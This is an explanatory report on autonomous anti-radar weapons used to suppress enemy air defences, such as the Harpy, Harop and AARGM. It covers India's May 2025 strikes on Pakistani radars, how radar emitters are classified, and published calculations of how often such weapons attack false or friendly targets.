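# Autonomous weapons and the suppression of enemy air defences: how automated targeting errors are assessed

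## What is the suppression of enemy air defences, and which weapons do it on their own?

The suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) means destroying or jamming the radars and missile batteries that threaten aircraft, or deterring their crews from using them. Air forces do this so that their other aircraft can operate near or over hostile territory. Many of the weapons they use find a radar by its own transmissions. Since the 1980s, some of these have been able to search an area, pick out a radar and dive into it without a person choosing that particular radar. They are among the oldest weapons to fit the modern definition of an autonomous weapon. Like newer ones, they can select the wrong target, including a radar that belongs to their own side.

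### A missile battery and how to silence it

A surface-to-air missile battery is a group of vehicles or trailers spread across a site. Its search radar detects aircraft at long range. A tracking radar, also called a fire-control radar, follows an aircraft precisely enough to guide a missile to it. Launchers hold the missiles, and a crew in the command post watches the combined radar picture and decides when to fire. Designs differ, and the American Patriot uses a single radar for both searching and tracking. Armed forces usually link several batteries to early-warning radars and fighter aircraft, so that a crew can learn of a raid before its own radar detects it.

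The radar is the obvious part to attack, because launchers cannot guide their missiles without one. On 21 November 2026 an Iranian drone destroyed the radar of a US Patriot battery in Bahrain, according to Militarnyi's *Iran Destroys Patriot Radar in Bahrain, U.S. Officials Acknowledge Loss* (2026), citing two US officials who spoke to the *New York Times*. A Pentagon spokesman called most of the newspaper's report inaccurate but did not address the radar. The case is evidence of the radar's value as a target, but it does not show that the drone was autonomous, because Militarnyi does not report how the drone found the radar.

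Attacking an air defence battery is dangerous because its missiles can reach most aircraft that come close enough to strike it. The attacker also has to act quickly, before the crew can switch the radar off or drive it away. Leaving air defences alone is risky too. On 7 May 2025, at the start of a four-day conflict with Pakistan, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure but did not attack Pakistan's air defences. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, infers that India wanted to signal restraint, and judges from imagery and debris that India probably lost at least two fighters. Layton (2025), in *The four-day near-peer air war*, attributes the losses to missiles from Pakistani fighters, while some analysts whom Ladwig cites point to long-range missiles from the ground. Ground radars mattered on either account, since Layton lists them among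 the sensors Pakistan used to monitor the airspace.

India then kept its crewed aircraft out of action for two days. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports no evidence that either country's crewed aircraft entered the other's airspace at any point, and treats this as a sign that both took the opposing air defences seriously.

An air force can suppress enemy air defences without destroying them. The electronic-warfare journal JED (2024) distinguishes jamming, which defeats radars and disrupts communications to open a path for aircraft, from attacks with missiles and precision weapons on radar sites, batteries and command posts. The US Air Force calls the destructive part of suppression "destruction of enemy air defenses", or DEAD.

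The threat of attack can also suppress air defences. A crew that suspects an anti-radar weapon is overhead may leave its radar off, which makes the battery much less dangerous during that time. Ladwig thinks that India's attacks on Pakistani radars in the days after 7 May had this effect as well as doing physical damage. The effect is temporary, because an undamaged battery can switch its radar back on an hour later. A weapon that can stay aloft for hours is therefore especially useful for suppression, because its presence alone can keep radars off. But the long flight also gives it more time to come across something that is not its target.

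### From a chosen radar to an unknown one

An anti-radiation missile steers towards the source of a radar signal. It is the least independent of the radar-hunting weapons when the crew fires it at a radar they have already picked. Receivers on the aircraft detect the radar's signal, the crew decides to attack that radar, and the missile follows the signal to it.

Other missiles use lock-on after launch, which means they leave the aircraft before their seeker, the sensor in the nose, has found a target. The crew sends the missile towards the radar's approximate location, and the seeker switches on in flight and searches for the radar's signal. A person has still chosen the target, but the missile has to find it and could home in on another transmitter in the seeker's view instead.

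A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack or runs out of fuel, so its users can launch it without a known target. The standard example is the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). Crews launch it from canisters on land or on a ship, and IAI advertises that they can do so "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The Harpy flies to its search area and circles. When its receiver picks up a transmission that appears to match what its users want to attack, it dives onto the source, vertically if necessary.

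*HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (IAI, 2025), a sales brochure, claims over 40 years of operational experience, which would put the weapon's first use no later than 1985. *India’s Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan* (Nautiyal, 2025), a news-agency report, says the weapon can fly missions of up to nine hours and carries a high-explosive warhead. IAI's own material does not give the warhead's weight and identifies the buyers only as "several Air Forces", though India appears to be one of them.

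IAI calls the Harpy "fully autonomous". Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, warns against relying on such descriptions from manufacturers, because some companies use "autonomy" to suggest innovation, others stress human decisions with an eye to the public debate, and the real extent of automation is often hard to tell from either. The Harpy's design does support the claim. If nobody knows where the radar is at launch, and the weapon is "fire and forget", as IAI also describes it, then the munition has to make the final target selection. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, report that the Harpy is widely regarded as an autonomous weapon, but that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode.

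The smaller Mini Harpy, which dates from 2019, carries a camera as well as a radar-seeking receiver, so it can also attack targets that transmit nothing. IAI lists a weight of 50 kg, a 7 kg warhead, a range of 100 km and at least 80 minutes in the air. It offers users a choice of "man in the loop" or fully autonomous operation. According to Kayser, in the operator-controlled mode a person watches a video feed, approves the strike and can call it off up to the last moment. Kayser finds it unclear what the autonomous mode involves, but thinks the munition most likely attacks without approval.

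The Mini Harpy has an operator in charge, which makes it more typical of loitering munitions than the Harpy. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired. They found that makers advertise most existing types as needing a person to authorise each strike.

### India's attacks on Pakistani radars in May 2025

These munitions were also used in the four-day conflict, a recent and fairly well-documented case. Early on 8 May, the day after suffering significant losses in its first raid, India attacked air-defence radars and systems at some eleven Pakistani military sites. Layton identifies the weapons as Harpy and Harop munitions, probably with target drones flown alongside as decoys. The Harop is related to the Harpy and has a 50-pound (23 kg) warhead. An operator can steer it by camera, or it can find and attack a radar on its own, according to TWZ's *India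 launched dozens of Israeli made Harop attack drones Pakistan claims*.

Pakistani officials acknowledged that four soldiers had been wounded and a radar partially damaged, said that one civilian had died, and claimed to have shot down 25 drones. In a second round that night, India said that its drones had hit four air-defence sites and destroyed one radar, while Pakistan claimed to have shot down 48 drones. Ladwig also reports attacks with loitering munitions on radar sites at Chunian and Pasrur, where open-source imagery suggests damage to important sensors. He considers the public evidence for this second round more limited than for the first.

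India's defence ministry announced that an air-defence system at Lahore "has been neutralized" but, as TWZ noted, did not name the weapon. *Silent Wings over Vermilion Skies* (Pradhan, 2025), written four days after the ceasefire, refers to the "possible use" of such munitions. The evidence that India used Harpy or Harop is largely photographs of debris that some analysts judged consistent with those weapons, and the Stimson Center describes the amount of disinformation in the conflict as exceptional.

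Later studies are also disputed. Ladwig draws on a Swiss report by the military historian Adrien Fontanellaz, which the Indian magazine Swarajya presents as an independent assessment. In a Pakistani newspaper column, *Operation Sindoor report collapses under scrutiny*, Najam (2026) accuses the same report of amplifying Indian official narratives. Still, both governments agree that India attacked air-defence sites with drones and that at least one radar was damaged. The debris cannot show whether an operator or the weapon chose each radar, because a wrecked Harop looks the same whether or not an operator was steering it.

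### The three American categories

The United States classifies autonomous weapons by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. The Department of Defense directive that sets US policy on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three categories, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches to the more familiar terms human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

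A semi-autonomous weapon system (human in the loop) engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An anti-radiation missile is semi-autonomous when its crew has selected the radar. A lock-on-after-launch missile can also qualify, but only if its users rely on tactics and procedures that maximise the likelihood that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are the ones they selected. A crew that fired the same missile into an area hoping that a radar would start transmitting would struggle to meet that condition.

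An autonomous weapon system (human out of the loop) can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Harpy meets this definition if its users operate it as IAI advertises. They choose which types of enemy radar it attacks, but the Department of Defense does not count this as selecting a specific target group, which must be a discrete set, such as a particular flight of aircraft, rather than a general class of targets or a particular model.

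The remaining category, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system (human on the loop), is a subset of autonomous weapon systems. The weapon can still select and engage targets by itself, but its operator can step in and end the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Mini Harpy would belong to this category if it selected a radar in its autonomous mode while a person watched and could abort the attack. If that person has to approve the strike first, the same munition is semi-autonomous. The difference matters because many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials that semi-autonomous ones do not.

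### Friendly fire, unintended engagements and IFF

Friendly fire, also called fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. In SEAD, an anti-radar weapon may home in on a friendly radar, or the crew of a friendly battery may take a returning aircraft for an attacker.

"Unintended engagement" is a broader US term. It covers any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. A strike on an airport's radar or an ally's battery would count. The Department of Defense wants to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

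Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that lets an aircraft show it is friendly. A ground station or another aircraft sends a coded question, and equipment on board returns the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because it may be civilian or have broken equipment. Armed forces developed IFF mainly for aircraft, so it helps an air defence battery's crew decide whether to fire but is little help to a munition that has found an unknown radar on the ground.

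### Why radar hunting was automated early

A radar has to send out strong radio pulses to detect aircraft, and a distant receiver can pick these up and measure the direction they come from. *Flexible, Smart, and Lethal*, an article on US SEAD doctrine, includes among its basic points that friendly forces can detect and locate ground radars when they emit. Engineers in the 1980s could therefore build a weapon that followed a radar signal, long before they could build one that reliably recognised a parked lorry in a camera image.

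Speed was another reason to let these weapons attack without an operator's approval. IAI, in a passage quoted by Kayser, says some targets "'blink' for a few seconds at a time" and recommends a munition that is already overhead when they appear. The radar may stop transmitting before an operator can receive an alert, study it and send back an approval. The link to the operator may also fail over a long distance or under jamming. Radar crews know this and limit their transmissions. Ladwig attributes the resilience of India's air defences in May 2025 partly to "emission discipline", with optical sensors and other intelligence filling in while radars stayed off. He also thinks Pakistan sent waves of drones partly to provoke Indian crews into switching on their radars, so that it could map them.

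A weapon that homes on radar pulses also targets an object rather than a person, so it never has to distinguish soldiers from civilians. For that reason, some people regard anti-radar weapons as a tolerable exception to limits on autonomy. But an attack on a radar can still injure the crew working beside it, as happened to the four wounded Pakistani soldiers. A radar pulse also does not identify its owner. Opposing armies sometimes operate the same model of radar, and civilian radars transmit as well.

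## How does such a weapon tell an enemy radar from anything else?

A radar-hunting weapon compares the signals it receives with stored descriptions of the radars its users want to attack. If a signal matches closely enough, the weapon attacks the place the signal comes from. This process does not directly test who owns the radar.

Makers publish little about how their weapons distinguish enemy radars from other emitters. IAI advertises that the Harpy "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" radars and that its seeker covers a wide range of frequencies, but gives no further detail. Researchers publish more about electronic support measures (ESM), the passive receivers that ships, aircraft and satellites use to identify radars. The task is the same for both until the moment of attack, so the published ESM methods are the best available guide to how a munition identifies a radar.

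### Sorting the pulses

The receiver turns incoming radio energy into a list with one entry for each pulse. An entry typically gives the pulse's arrival time, direction, frequency, length and strength, according to *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field. The first errors arise here, because the receiver misses weak pulses and noise distorts its measurements of others. Both errors are more common with radars that spread low power over a wide band of frequencies to make themselves hard to detect.

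Several radars usually transmit at once, so their pulses arrive mixed together. Software has to sort them into one group per radar, which engineers call deinterleaving. Older methods rely on regular timing. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second produces one every millisecond, and software can pick that interval out of the mixture. This stops working when many pulses are missing or when the radar varies its interval, as many modern ones do. Other methods group pulses with similar direction, frequency and length, but a modern radar can also change its frequency and pulse length, and may then look like several radars.

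This step is far from solved. In *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, Agnihotri and Kaur (2026) trained a neural network on a public collection of simulated radar pulses and tested it on 1,849 stretches of 256 pulses each. On average, a stretch contained pulses from about nine radars, but the network found about 19. It scored 0.58 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when a group of pulses attributed to one radar includes another radar's pulses or lacks some of its own. A traditional method based on pulse intervals scored 0.44. On easier streams with five radars, the network scored 0.83, which fell to 0.75 when the researchers deleted 30% of the pulses.

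An error in sorting pulses carries over into the later steps of identification. If the software splits one radar's pulses into two groups, each group has gaps, so the measured interval between pulses is wrong. If it merges pulses from two radars, the combined pattern matches neither. In the worst case, a merged group that includes pulses from a friendly radar could resemble the signal of an enemy radar.

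### Comparing the signal with a library

For each group of pulses, the software calculates features that no single pulse has, such as the interval between pulses or the time the antenna takes to rotate. It averages these into a signature and looks for the closest entry in an emitter library, a database of known radars and their signals. The output is the name of a radar type, usually with a score for how well the signature matches. *Specific Radar Recognition Based on Characteristics of Emitted Radio Waveforms*, which describes this procedure, warns that the incoming signals "may have a high degree of inherent uncertainty" because of how receivers collect and process them.

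The library's quality depends on the intelligence used to build it. *Estimating the Instantaneous Frequency of Linear and Nonlinear Frequency Modulated Radar Signals* explains that armed forces intercept and study foreign radar signals in peacetime, and that electronic intelligence services build national databases from long-term analysis. A radar never switched on within range of a foreign receiver will have no entry. An entry can also go out of date, for instance when new software changes how a radar transmits.

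Entries can also overlap. A radar that can operate in many ways needs an entry that covers a broad range of values, and a broad entry is more likely to fit another radar. Two types that share a frequency band and use similar pulse intervals may be impossible to tell apart by those features alone.

### How often machines name the right type

Zuo, Ren and Li (2026), in *A Masked Representation Alignment-Based Self-Supervised Learning Method for Radar Emitter Recognition*, tested a neural network on simulated and real radar signals. They first had it learn general patterns from unlabelled pulse sequences, then trained it on labelled examples, 200 per radar type for the real signals. It correctly identified 99.25% of simulated signals from five radar types. On real signals recorded by satellites, its accuracy was 98.40% for 13 shipborne types, 95.47% for 14 land-based types and 86.68% for a separate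 set of 11 shipborne types. The land-based result, about 32 errors in 700 test sequences, is the most relevant to attacks on air defences.

In the hardest set, the network mostly confused radars that shared a frequency band. One of the most difficult pairs was a radar and its improved version, whose frequencies and pulse intervals overlap heavily. Accuracy also fell with shorter sequences, to 71.43% for those of 32 pulses or fewer, which matters because a careful crew may transmit only briefly. That figure may rest on very few examples, though, since ten correct answers out of fourteen would produce it.

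Results in combat would probably be worse. Intelligence analysts labelled the real recordings and discarded any signal they could not identify with confidence, so the test left out the most ambiguous cases. Every test signal also came from a type in the training data. The simulated results look especially optimistic. When Zuo and colleagues removed half the pulses from the simulated signals, accuracy fell only to 98.60%, a much smaller drop than that from the simulated signals to the hardest real set. That set also had more types to distinguish, but the simulated interference probably left out much of what makes real signals difficult.

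The number of signal types a method must tell apart makes a large difference to its accuracy. *AIMC-Spec* (Cocks, Dreo and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower task, recognising the pattern of frequency or phase changes inside a single pulse. It introduces a simulated data set with 30 such patterns and tests five published methods on it. The best method was right 74.29% of the time when the signal was four times as strong as the noise, and 57.37% of the time when the noise was four times as strong as the signal. The same method scored 91.30% and 81.24% when it had only the 15 frequency-based patterns to choose from.

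Earlier papers had reported accuracies of about 90% or more, but they used private data and between 5 and 14 patterns. One simple network had scored 96.7% on six patterns at the higher noise level, but it scored 24.06% on all 30. Cocks and colleagues gave every network the same kind of input image, which may have put some at a disadvantage, but such a large fall suggests that a high score on a few patterns is a poor guide to performance on many. White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026) add in *RadarML* that very few studies use experimentally recorded signals and that many define the pulse patterns differently, so their results are hard to compare.

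### Friendly and civilian radars of the same type

Even a weapon that always identified a radar's type correctly could still attack a friendly radar, because opposing armies sometimes operate the same model. A weapon can also mistake a civilian radar for a military type if their pulses are similar. The Harpy's wide frequency coverage lets it detect more kinds of enemy radar, but probably also exposes it to more signals from radars unrelated to air defence.

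The receiver would have to recognise the individual set to tell two radars of the same model apart. *Real-Time Radar Classification Based on Software-Defined Radio Platforms* treats this as a separate task from recognising the type. Recognising an individual set is possible in principle because the components of any two transmitters differ slightly, and these differences leave traces in the signal.

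In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks could tell apart 12 radio transmitters of the same model, bought as one batch. The transmitters sent radar-like pulses across a chamber that absorbs reflections. When the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise, the best network achieved an F1 score above 0.98. When the signal was ten times as strong, it scored 0.71 on one kind of pulse and 0.57 on the other, and when signal and noise were equally strong, it did little better than guessing.

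Some of the test conditions favoured the network. The researchers had set the transmitters' filters to exaggerate the differences between units, and they trained and tested the network on one receiver channel in a single session. They have recordings from a second day and from other channels, but have not yet tested whether the network can still recognise the transmitters in them. This is a serious gap because White and colleagues warn that a network may learn the quirks of the receiver or the session instead of those of the transmitter. A munition would also need advance recordings of each friendly radar that remained valid for its own receiver months later.

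### Why "unknown" has to be a possible answer

Many classifiers must choose one of the types they learned in training. Typically, such a classifier gives the known types scores that add up to 100% and reports the type with the highest score. If the signal comes from an unfamiliar radar, the scores still add up to 100%, and the most similar known type gets most of the total. Qu and colleagues warn that such models may "force" an unfamiliar signal into the nearest known category, with catastrophic results. If that category is an enemy tracking radar, a weapon could attack a weather radar that was not in the training data, with no sign that anything was wrong.

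A high score does not protect against this, because it measures only how much better one known type fits than the others. *Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* reports a similar problem in software that uses a different sensor, an optical fibre, to identify disturbances such as people walking or digging nearby. The software was right 99.9% of the time on the kinds of disturbance it had trained on. It had not trained on climbing, which it almost always classified as walking, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

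The remedy is to let the classifier label a signal "unknown" when it isn't close enough to any known type. *Energy-based jamming pattern open set recognition via spiking wavelet transformer* describes one such classifier for jamming signals. When its designers tested it on 1,000 samples from two kinds of jamming absent from its training, it wrongly assigned only 15 of them to a known kind.

However, a classifier's ability to recognise unfamiliar signals can depend on the method it uses to reject them. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes a system that identifies drones by their radio signals. It was right 95.12% of the time on known drones and usually recognised unfamiliar ones as unfamiliar. When the researchers put a different rejection method into the same network, its accuracy on unfamiliar drones was about 94 percentage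 points lower. Accuracy on known types would not have revealed this failure, so developers have to test a classifier on types they kept out of its training.

Such tests may still be too easy, because the researchers choose which types to leave out. In practice, a new radar may well be an improved version of an old one, and Zuo and colleagues' results suggest that classifiers confuse such radars with their predecessors. A weapon that ignores signals classed as "unknown" will also ignore new enemy radars. The "unknown" label does not protect a friendly radar whose type is on the target list, because the classifier will recognise it.

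### Finding the radar, and losing it

Once the signal matches, the weapon must locate its source. A single receiver can measure the source's direction much more easily than its distance. A moving weapon can take bearings from several points along its path and calculate where they cross, or simply keep flying towards the source. A one-degree error in a bearing puts the estimate about 350 metres to one side at 20 kilometres, but only about 17 metres at one kilometre. Reflections from buildings or hills can also produce false bearings.

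The error therefore shrinks as the weapon approaches, provided that the radar keeps transmitting. If the crew switches the radar off, the weapon has only its last estimate of the radar's position, and that estimate will have a large error if the shutdown came early. If the crew drives a vehicle-mounted radar away, even an accurate estimate soon becomes wrong, and something else may be near that spot when the weapon arrives.

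The final decision depends on the match, the position and any rules that the users set before launch. A threshold determines how close the match must be. A stricter threshold misses more enemy radars but accepts fewer false targets. Because no threshold eliminates both errors, designers add safeguards that do not depend on the radar signal.

### A second sensor

One option is a sensor that can find the target after it stops transmitting. The Mini Harpy has a visible-light and infrared camera that its operator can use to find a radar that has shut down, or other parts of the battery such as launchers and command posts, according to Army Recognition's *IAI’s Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025). A camera can also show an operator that the supposed target is something else, such as an airport radar beside a terminal.

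The AARGM, an American anti-radiation missile carried by F/A-18 jets, has a small radar of its own. According to DOT&E's *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program*, an assessment for the 2017 fiscal year by the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, the missile first follows the enemy radar's signal, then switches on a millimetre-wave radar for the last part of the flight. Millimetre waves are short enough to pick out fairly small objects, so the missile can detect and track parts of the air-defence battery even when the enemy radar isn't transmitting.

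Neither sensor can establish who owns the target. A friendly Patriot radar looks like any other Patriot radar to both a camera and a millimetre-wave seeker. The second sensor searches only the area to which the first one led it, so a large position error can leave the real target out of view. Cloud or smoke can obscure a camera's picture, and noise makes radar recognition less accurate. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a system that recognises targets from radar echoes, was right more than 90% of the time in moderate noise but about 80% when the noise was ten times as strong as the signal.

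The AARGM's test record shows that two sensors do not guarantee a hit. In tests that ended in 2012, the US Navy fired 12 missiles, and DOT&E concluded that the weapon was not operationally effective. Before two of the shots, the Navy warned that the missile would probably fail against the planned threat because of a classified deficiency. The Navy then changed the scenario without the testers' consent, and the testers counted both shots as failures.

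The Navy later fired eight missiles with updated software. Two hit the ground "significant distances away from their intended targets", according to DOT&E, and had little or no effect on those targets. The causes are classified. The Navy made corrections but put the software into service in July 2017 without firing more missiles to test the corrections. DOT&E also noted that only 24 of the 234 hours of test flying used the current version of the software.

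The public reports do not mention an AARGM attacking a friendly or civilian radar, or explain whether either miss began with a recognition error, a navigation fault or something else. They do show that a missile can end up far from its intended target even on a test range, where the testers know the position of every radar.

The problem remains in the longer-range successor, the AARGM-ER, which has the same millimetre-wave radar. DOT&E's 2025 fiscal year assessment, *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*, reports that one of that year's three test firings succeeded and that the data were still insufficient to judge the weapon's effectiveness. Most test ranges cannot reproduce the distances, targets and electronic conditions that the missile is meant to handle.

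### Limits on place and time

The AARGM also has a safeguard based on location. Before the flight, planners load what DOT&E calls Missile Impact Zones and Missile Avoidance Zones, which the missile applies using satellite and inertial navigation "in an effort to reduce fratricide". As the names suggest, the first kind marks where the missile may come down and the second where it must not. An avoidance zone around a friendly battery can protect it even if its radar signal matches the target list perfectly.

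But the zones are only as accurate as the planners' knowledge of where everyone is. A friendly battery that moves after launch may leave its protected area and enter a permitted one. A civilian radar that nobody recorded gets no protection. The missile must also locate itself accurately, so faults or interference in satellite navigation can weaken the safeguard. DOT&E's public reports do not include results on how well the zones worked.

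Time limits reduce the risk that this information will be out of date. A convoy travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in half an hour, so a map of friendly positions may be reliable for a missile that flies for a few minutes but badly out of date for a munition that circles for hours. Bode and Watts recommend that states control how long and over what area such weapons can operate, and keep autonomous ones out of populated places. But a shorter flight also keeps enemy radars switched off for less time.

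### Calling off an attack

Some weapons let an operator abandon a dive and try again. Army Recognition describes this ability in the Mini Harpy as a critical safety feature for cities and for operations with allies. Unlike a zone that planners fixed before launch, it lets a person respond to something new, such as a civilian vehicle arriving beside the target. Another pass also gives the sensors more time to collect data, which could help with short pulse sequences that are hard to classify.

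An operator can intervene only while the link to the weapon holds, and must notice the mistake in the seconds before impact, often using the same sensors that caused it. If the radar has stopped transmitting, another pass may provide no new signal to compare, and each pass uses fuel. Fire-and-forget weapons give the operator no chance to intervene.

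## How is the chance of attacking the wrong target calculated?

A weapon's chance of attacking the wrong target depends on how often its classifier errs and on how many false targets the weapon meets before it finds a real one. A false target is any object it could mistake for its target, such as a decoy, a civilian radar or a friendly battery. Even if the classifier wrongly accepts only one false target in forty, a weapon that passes 25 of them on one flight can easily attack one.

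The most detailed public calculations come from the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), the US Air Force's graduate school in Ohio. In the 2000s, researchers there studied small expendable weapons that would search an area for ground targets and attack them without an operator's approval. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) lists the suppression of enemy air defences among their possible missions. The designs mostly used sensors that form an image of the ground rather than radar receivers, but the calculation works for either because it needs only the sensor's error rates.

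Weapon makers publish too little for outsiders to put real values into the calculation. The numbers below illustrate how the risk changes and do not describe any weapon in service.

### The confusion matrix

A weapon that meets an object can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Engineers set these out in a table called a confusion matrix:

| | Object is a target | Object is a false target |
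|---|---|---|
| Weapon classes it as a target and attacks | d | f |
| Weapon classes it as a false target and flies on | 1 − d | 1 − f |

The detection rate, d, is the chance that the weapon accepts a real target when it encounters one. The false-attack rate, f, is the chance that it accepts a false target. Each column adds up to 1 because the weapon must classify every object as either a real target or a false one. A perfect weapon would have d = 1 and f = 0.

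A weapon that overlooks a target loses a chance to attack, but one that accepts a false target is wasted, because it can attack only once, and may also kill friendly forces or noncombatants. In *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, Kish (2005) says this risk should be calculated beforehand because an autonomous weapon removes the extra check against collateral damage that people provide in crewed systems.

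### The trade-off curve

Loosening the threshold raises both d and f. Plotting d against f for every possible threshold gives a trade-off curve called a receiver operating characteristic.

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, used this curve, which they adapted from a 1993 paper on medical diagnostic tests:

f = d / ((1 − c)d + c)

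The number c measures how well the sensor separates targets from false targets. Rearranging the formula shows that c is the odds of accepting a real target divided by the odds of accepting a false one. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. At c = 1 the sensor is useless, because it accepts real and false targets equally often. At c = 100, the value in all of Kish and colleagues' examples, the sensor can be set to accept about 91% of real targets and 9% of false ones.

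Other settings on the same curve give a much worse trade-off between detecting real targets and accepting false ones. With c = 100, a weapon that detects 90% of targets accepts about 8% of false ones. Raising detection to 99% raises false acceptances to about 50%.

The value of c depends on how the weapon flies as well as on its electronics. A slower weapon has more time to scan each object, and altitude and viewing angle also matter. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, explains that testers could estimate c by flying the weapon over a test area with representative targets and false targets, recording how often it classified them correctly at several thresholds, and fitting the curve to the results. This takes many trials if f is small.

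### From one object to a whole flight

In Kish and colleagues' simplest case, a weapon with a single warhead flies over a search area once, at constant speed. The area contains one target, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and an average of N false targets at random places. The number of false targets follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that occur independently at a steady average rate, so a particular flight may meet more or fewer than N.

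Let x be the fraction of the area that the weapon has searched. It has met Nx false targets on average, and it accepts each with probability f, so the average number of mistakes would be fNx. In a Poisson distribution with that average, the chance of no mistakes is exp(−fNx), where exp is the exponential function. If the average is 1, the chance is about 37%.

For the weapon to hit its target in the next small slice of the area, dx, the target must lie in that slice, which has probability dx. The weapon must also recognise it, with probability d, and must not already have destroyed itself on a false target, with probability exp(−fNx). Multiplying these together and adding up all the slices from x = 0 to x = 1 gives:

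P(target attacked) = d(1 − exp(−fN)) / (fN)

The part after d is the average chance that the weapon is still flying when it reaches the target. The weapon ends its flight without attacking anything only if it overlooks the target and rejects every false target, which has probability (1 − d)exp(−fN). All remaining flights end in an attack on a false target:

P(false target attacked) = 1 − P(target attacked) − (1 − d)exp(−fN)

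The false-attack rate, f, and the number of false targets, N, appear in these formulas only as the product fN. Doubling the number of false targets therefore has the same effect as doubling the false-attack rate, and a planner cannot judge how dangerous the weapon is from f alone.

### A worked example

Kish and colleagues take c = 100 and N = 25. At the threshold that produces the most hits, the detection rate is 0.723 and the curve gives a false-attack rate, f, of about 2.5% per object. The product fN is about 0.64, so the weapon has on average a 74% chance of still being in the air when it reaches its target. Multiplying that by 0.723 gives 53.5%, the share of flights that hit the target. Another 31.8% hit a false target, and 14.7% attack nothing.

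A weapon that mistakes one false target in forty for a real one thus attacks a false target on almost one flight in three. About 37% of its attacks are on the wrong object.

The table shows how the outcome changes with the threshold. The rows for 0.563 and 0.723 are Kish and colleagues' results, and the rest apply their formulas to other thresholds.

| d | f per false target | Hits the target | Hits a false target | Attacks nothing |
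|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.0% | 44.3% | 16.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.563 | 1.3% | 48.3% | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| 0.723 | 2.5% | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% |
| 0.900 | 8.3% | 38.1% | 60.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.990 | 49.7% | 8.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% |

In this case, a weapon that detects 99% of targets is nearly useless because it almost always attacks something else first. A high detection rate advertised by a manufacturer is of little use without the false-attack rate at the same threshold.

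The row for 0.563 shows the best the weapon can do if a commander allows false attacks on no more than 20% of flights. Compared with the setting that maximises hits, false attacks fall by more than a third, while hits fall by only about five in every hundred flights. The main drawback is that twice as many weapons attack nothing. This looks worthwhile unless the weapons are scarce or the target is urgent.

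Adjusting the threshold cannot always meet a commander's requirements. Kish's dissertation describes a hypothetical commander who wants a better than 50% chance of hitting a target and a less than 30% chance of attacking any false target, in an area where some parts contain more false targets than others. The analysts in the example vary the threshold during the flight and consider weapons with one to five warheads, but no option meets both requirements. The commander would have to accept a higher risk of attacking a false target, accept a lower chance of hitting a real one, or change the plan.

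Small differences in sensor quality also have large effects. Schulz compared the formulas with a simulation in which a weapon met ten false targets on average. When the weapon classified 95% of real targets and 95% of false targets correctly, the formulas gave 74.8% hits and 22.2% false attacks. At 85% accuracy, they gave 44.0% hits and 52.6% false attacks. The simulation produced similar figures, including 74% hits and 20% false attacks at 95% accuracy. This agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the formulas are realistic, because the simulation drew its classification errors from the same confusion matrix.

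The weapon is less likely to attack a false target when the area contains more real ones. In another of Kish and colleagues' examples, an area holds on average 50 false targets and five real ones. The best threshold is stricter, at d = 0.513, because a weapon that overlooks one target may still find another. It hits a real target on 79.3% of flights and a false target on 16.1%. Suppression missions often face the opposite conditions, with a few enemy radars transmitting briefly among many other emitters.

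### If some of the false targets are friends

Kish and colleagues do not separate friendly forces from other false targets, but their example can be extended to do so. The figures that follow are not in their paper. Suppose that two of the 25 expected false targets are friendly batteries, and that the weapon is as likely to accept them as any of the others. These batteries would receive 2/25, or 8%, of the false attacks. Since 31.8% of flights end in a false attack, about 2.5% of flights would end in an attack on a friendly battery. After 27 flights, at least one such attack would be more likely than not. With the 20% cap, the rate falls to 1.6% of flights.

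Assuming that all false targets are equally easy to confuse with the real one is optimistic in SEAD, where a friendly radar may be the same model as an enemy one. The weapon would then accept the friendly radar as readily as a real target, with a probability of 0.723 instead of 0.025. If two such radars are present on average, scattered at random like the other targets, the same formulas predict that the weapon attacks a friendly radar on about 47% of flights and that hits on the target fall to 31%. The two matching radars cause far more wrong attacks than the other 23 false targets combined. The threshold offers almost no protection, because any setting strict enough to reject the friendly radars would also reject the enemy's.

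In the model's terms, avoidance zones like the AARGM's remove the most dangerous objects from the search area instead of improving the classifier.

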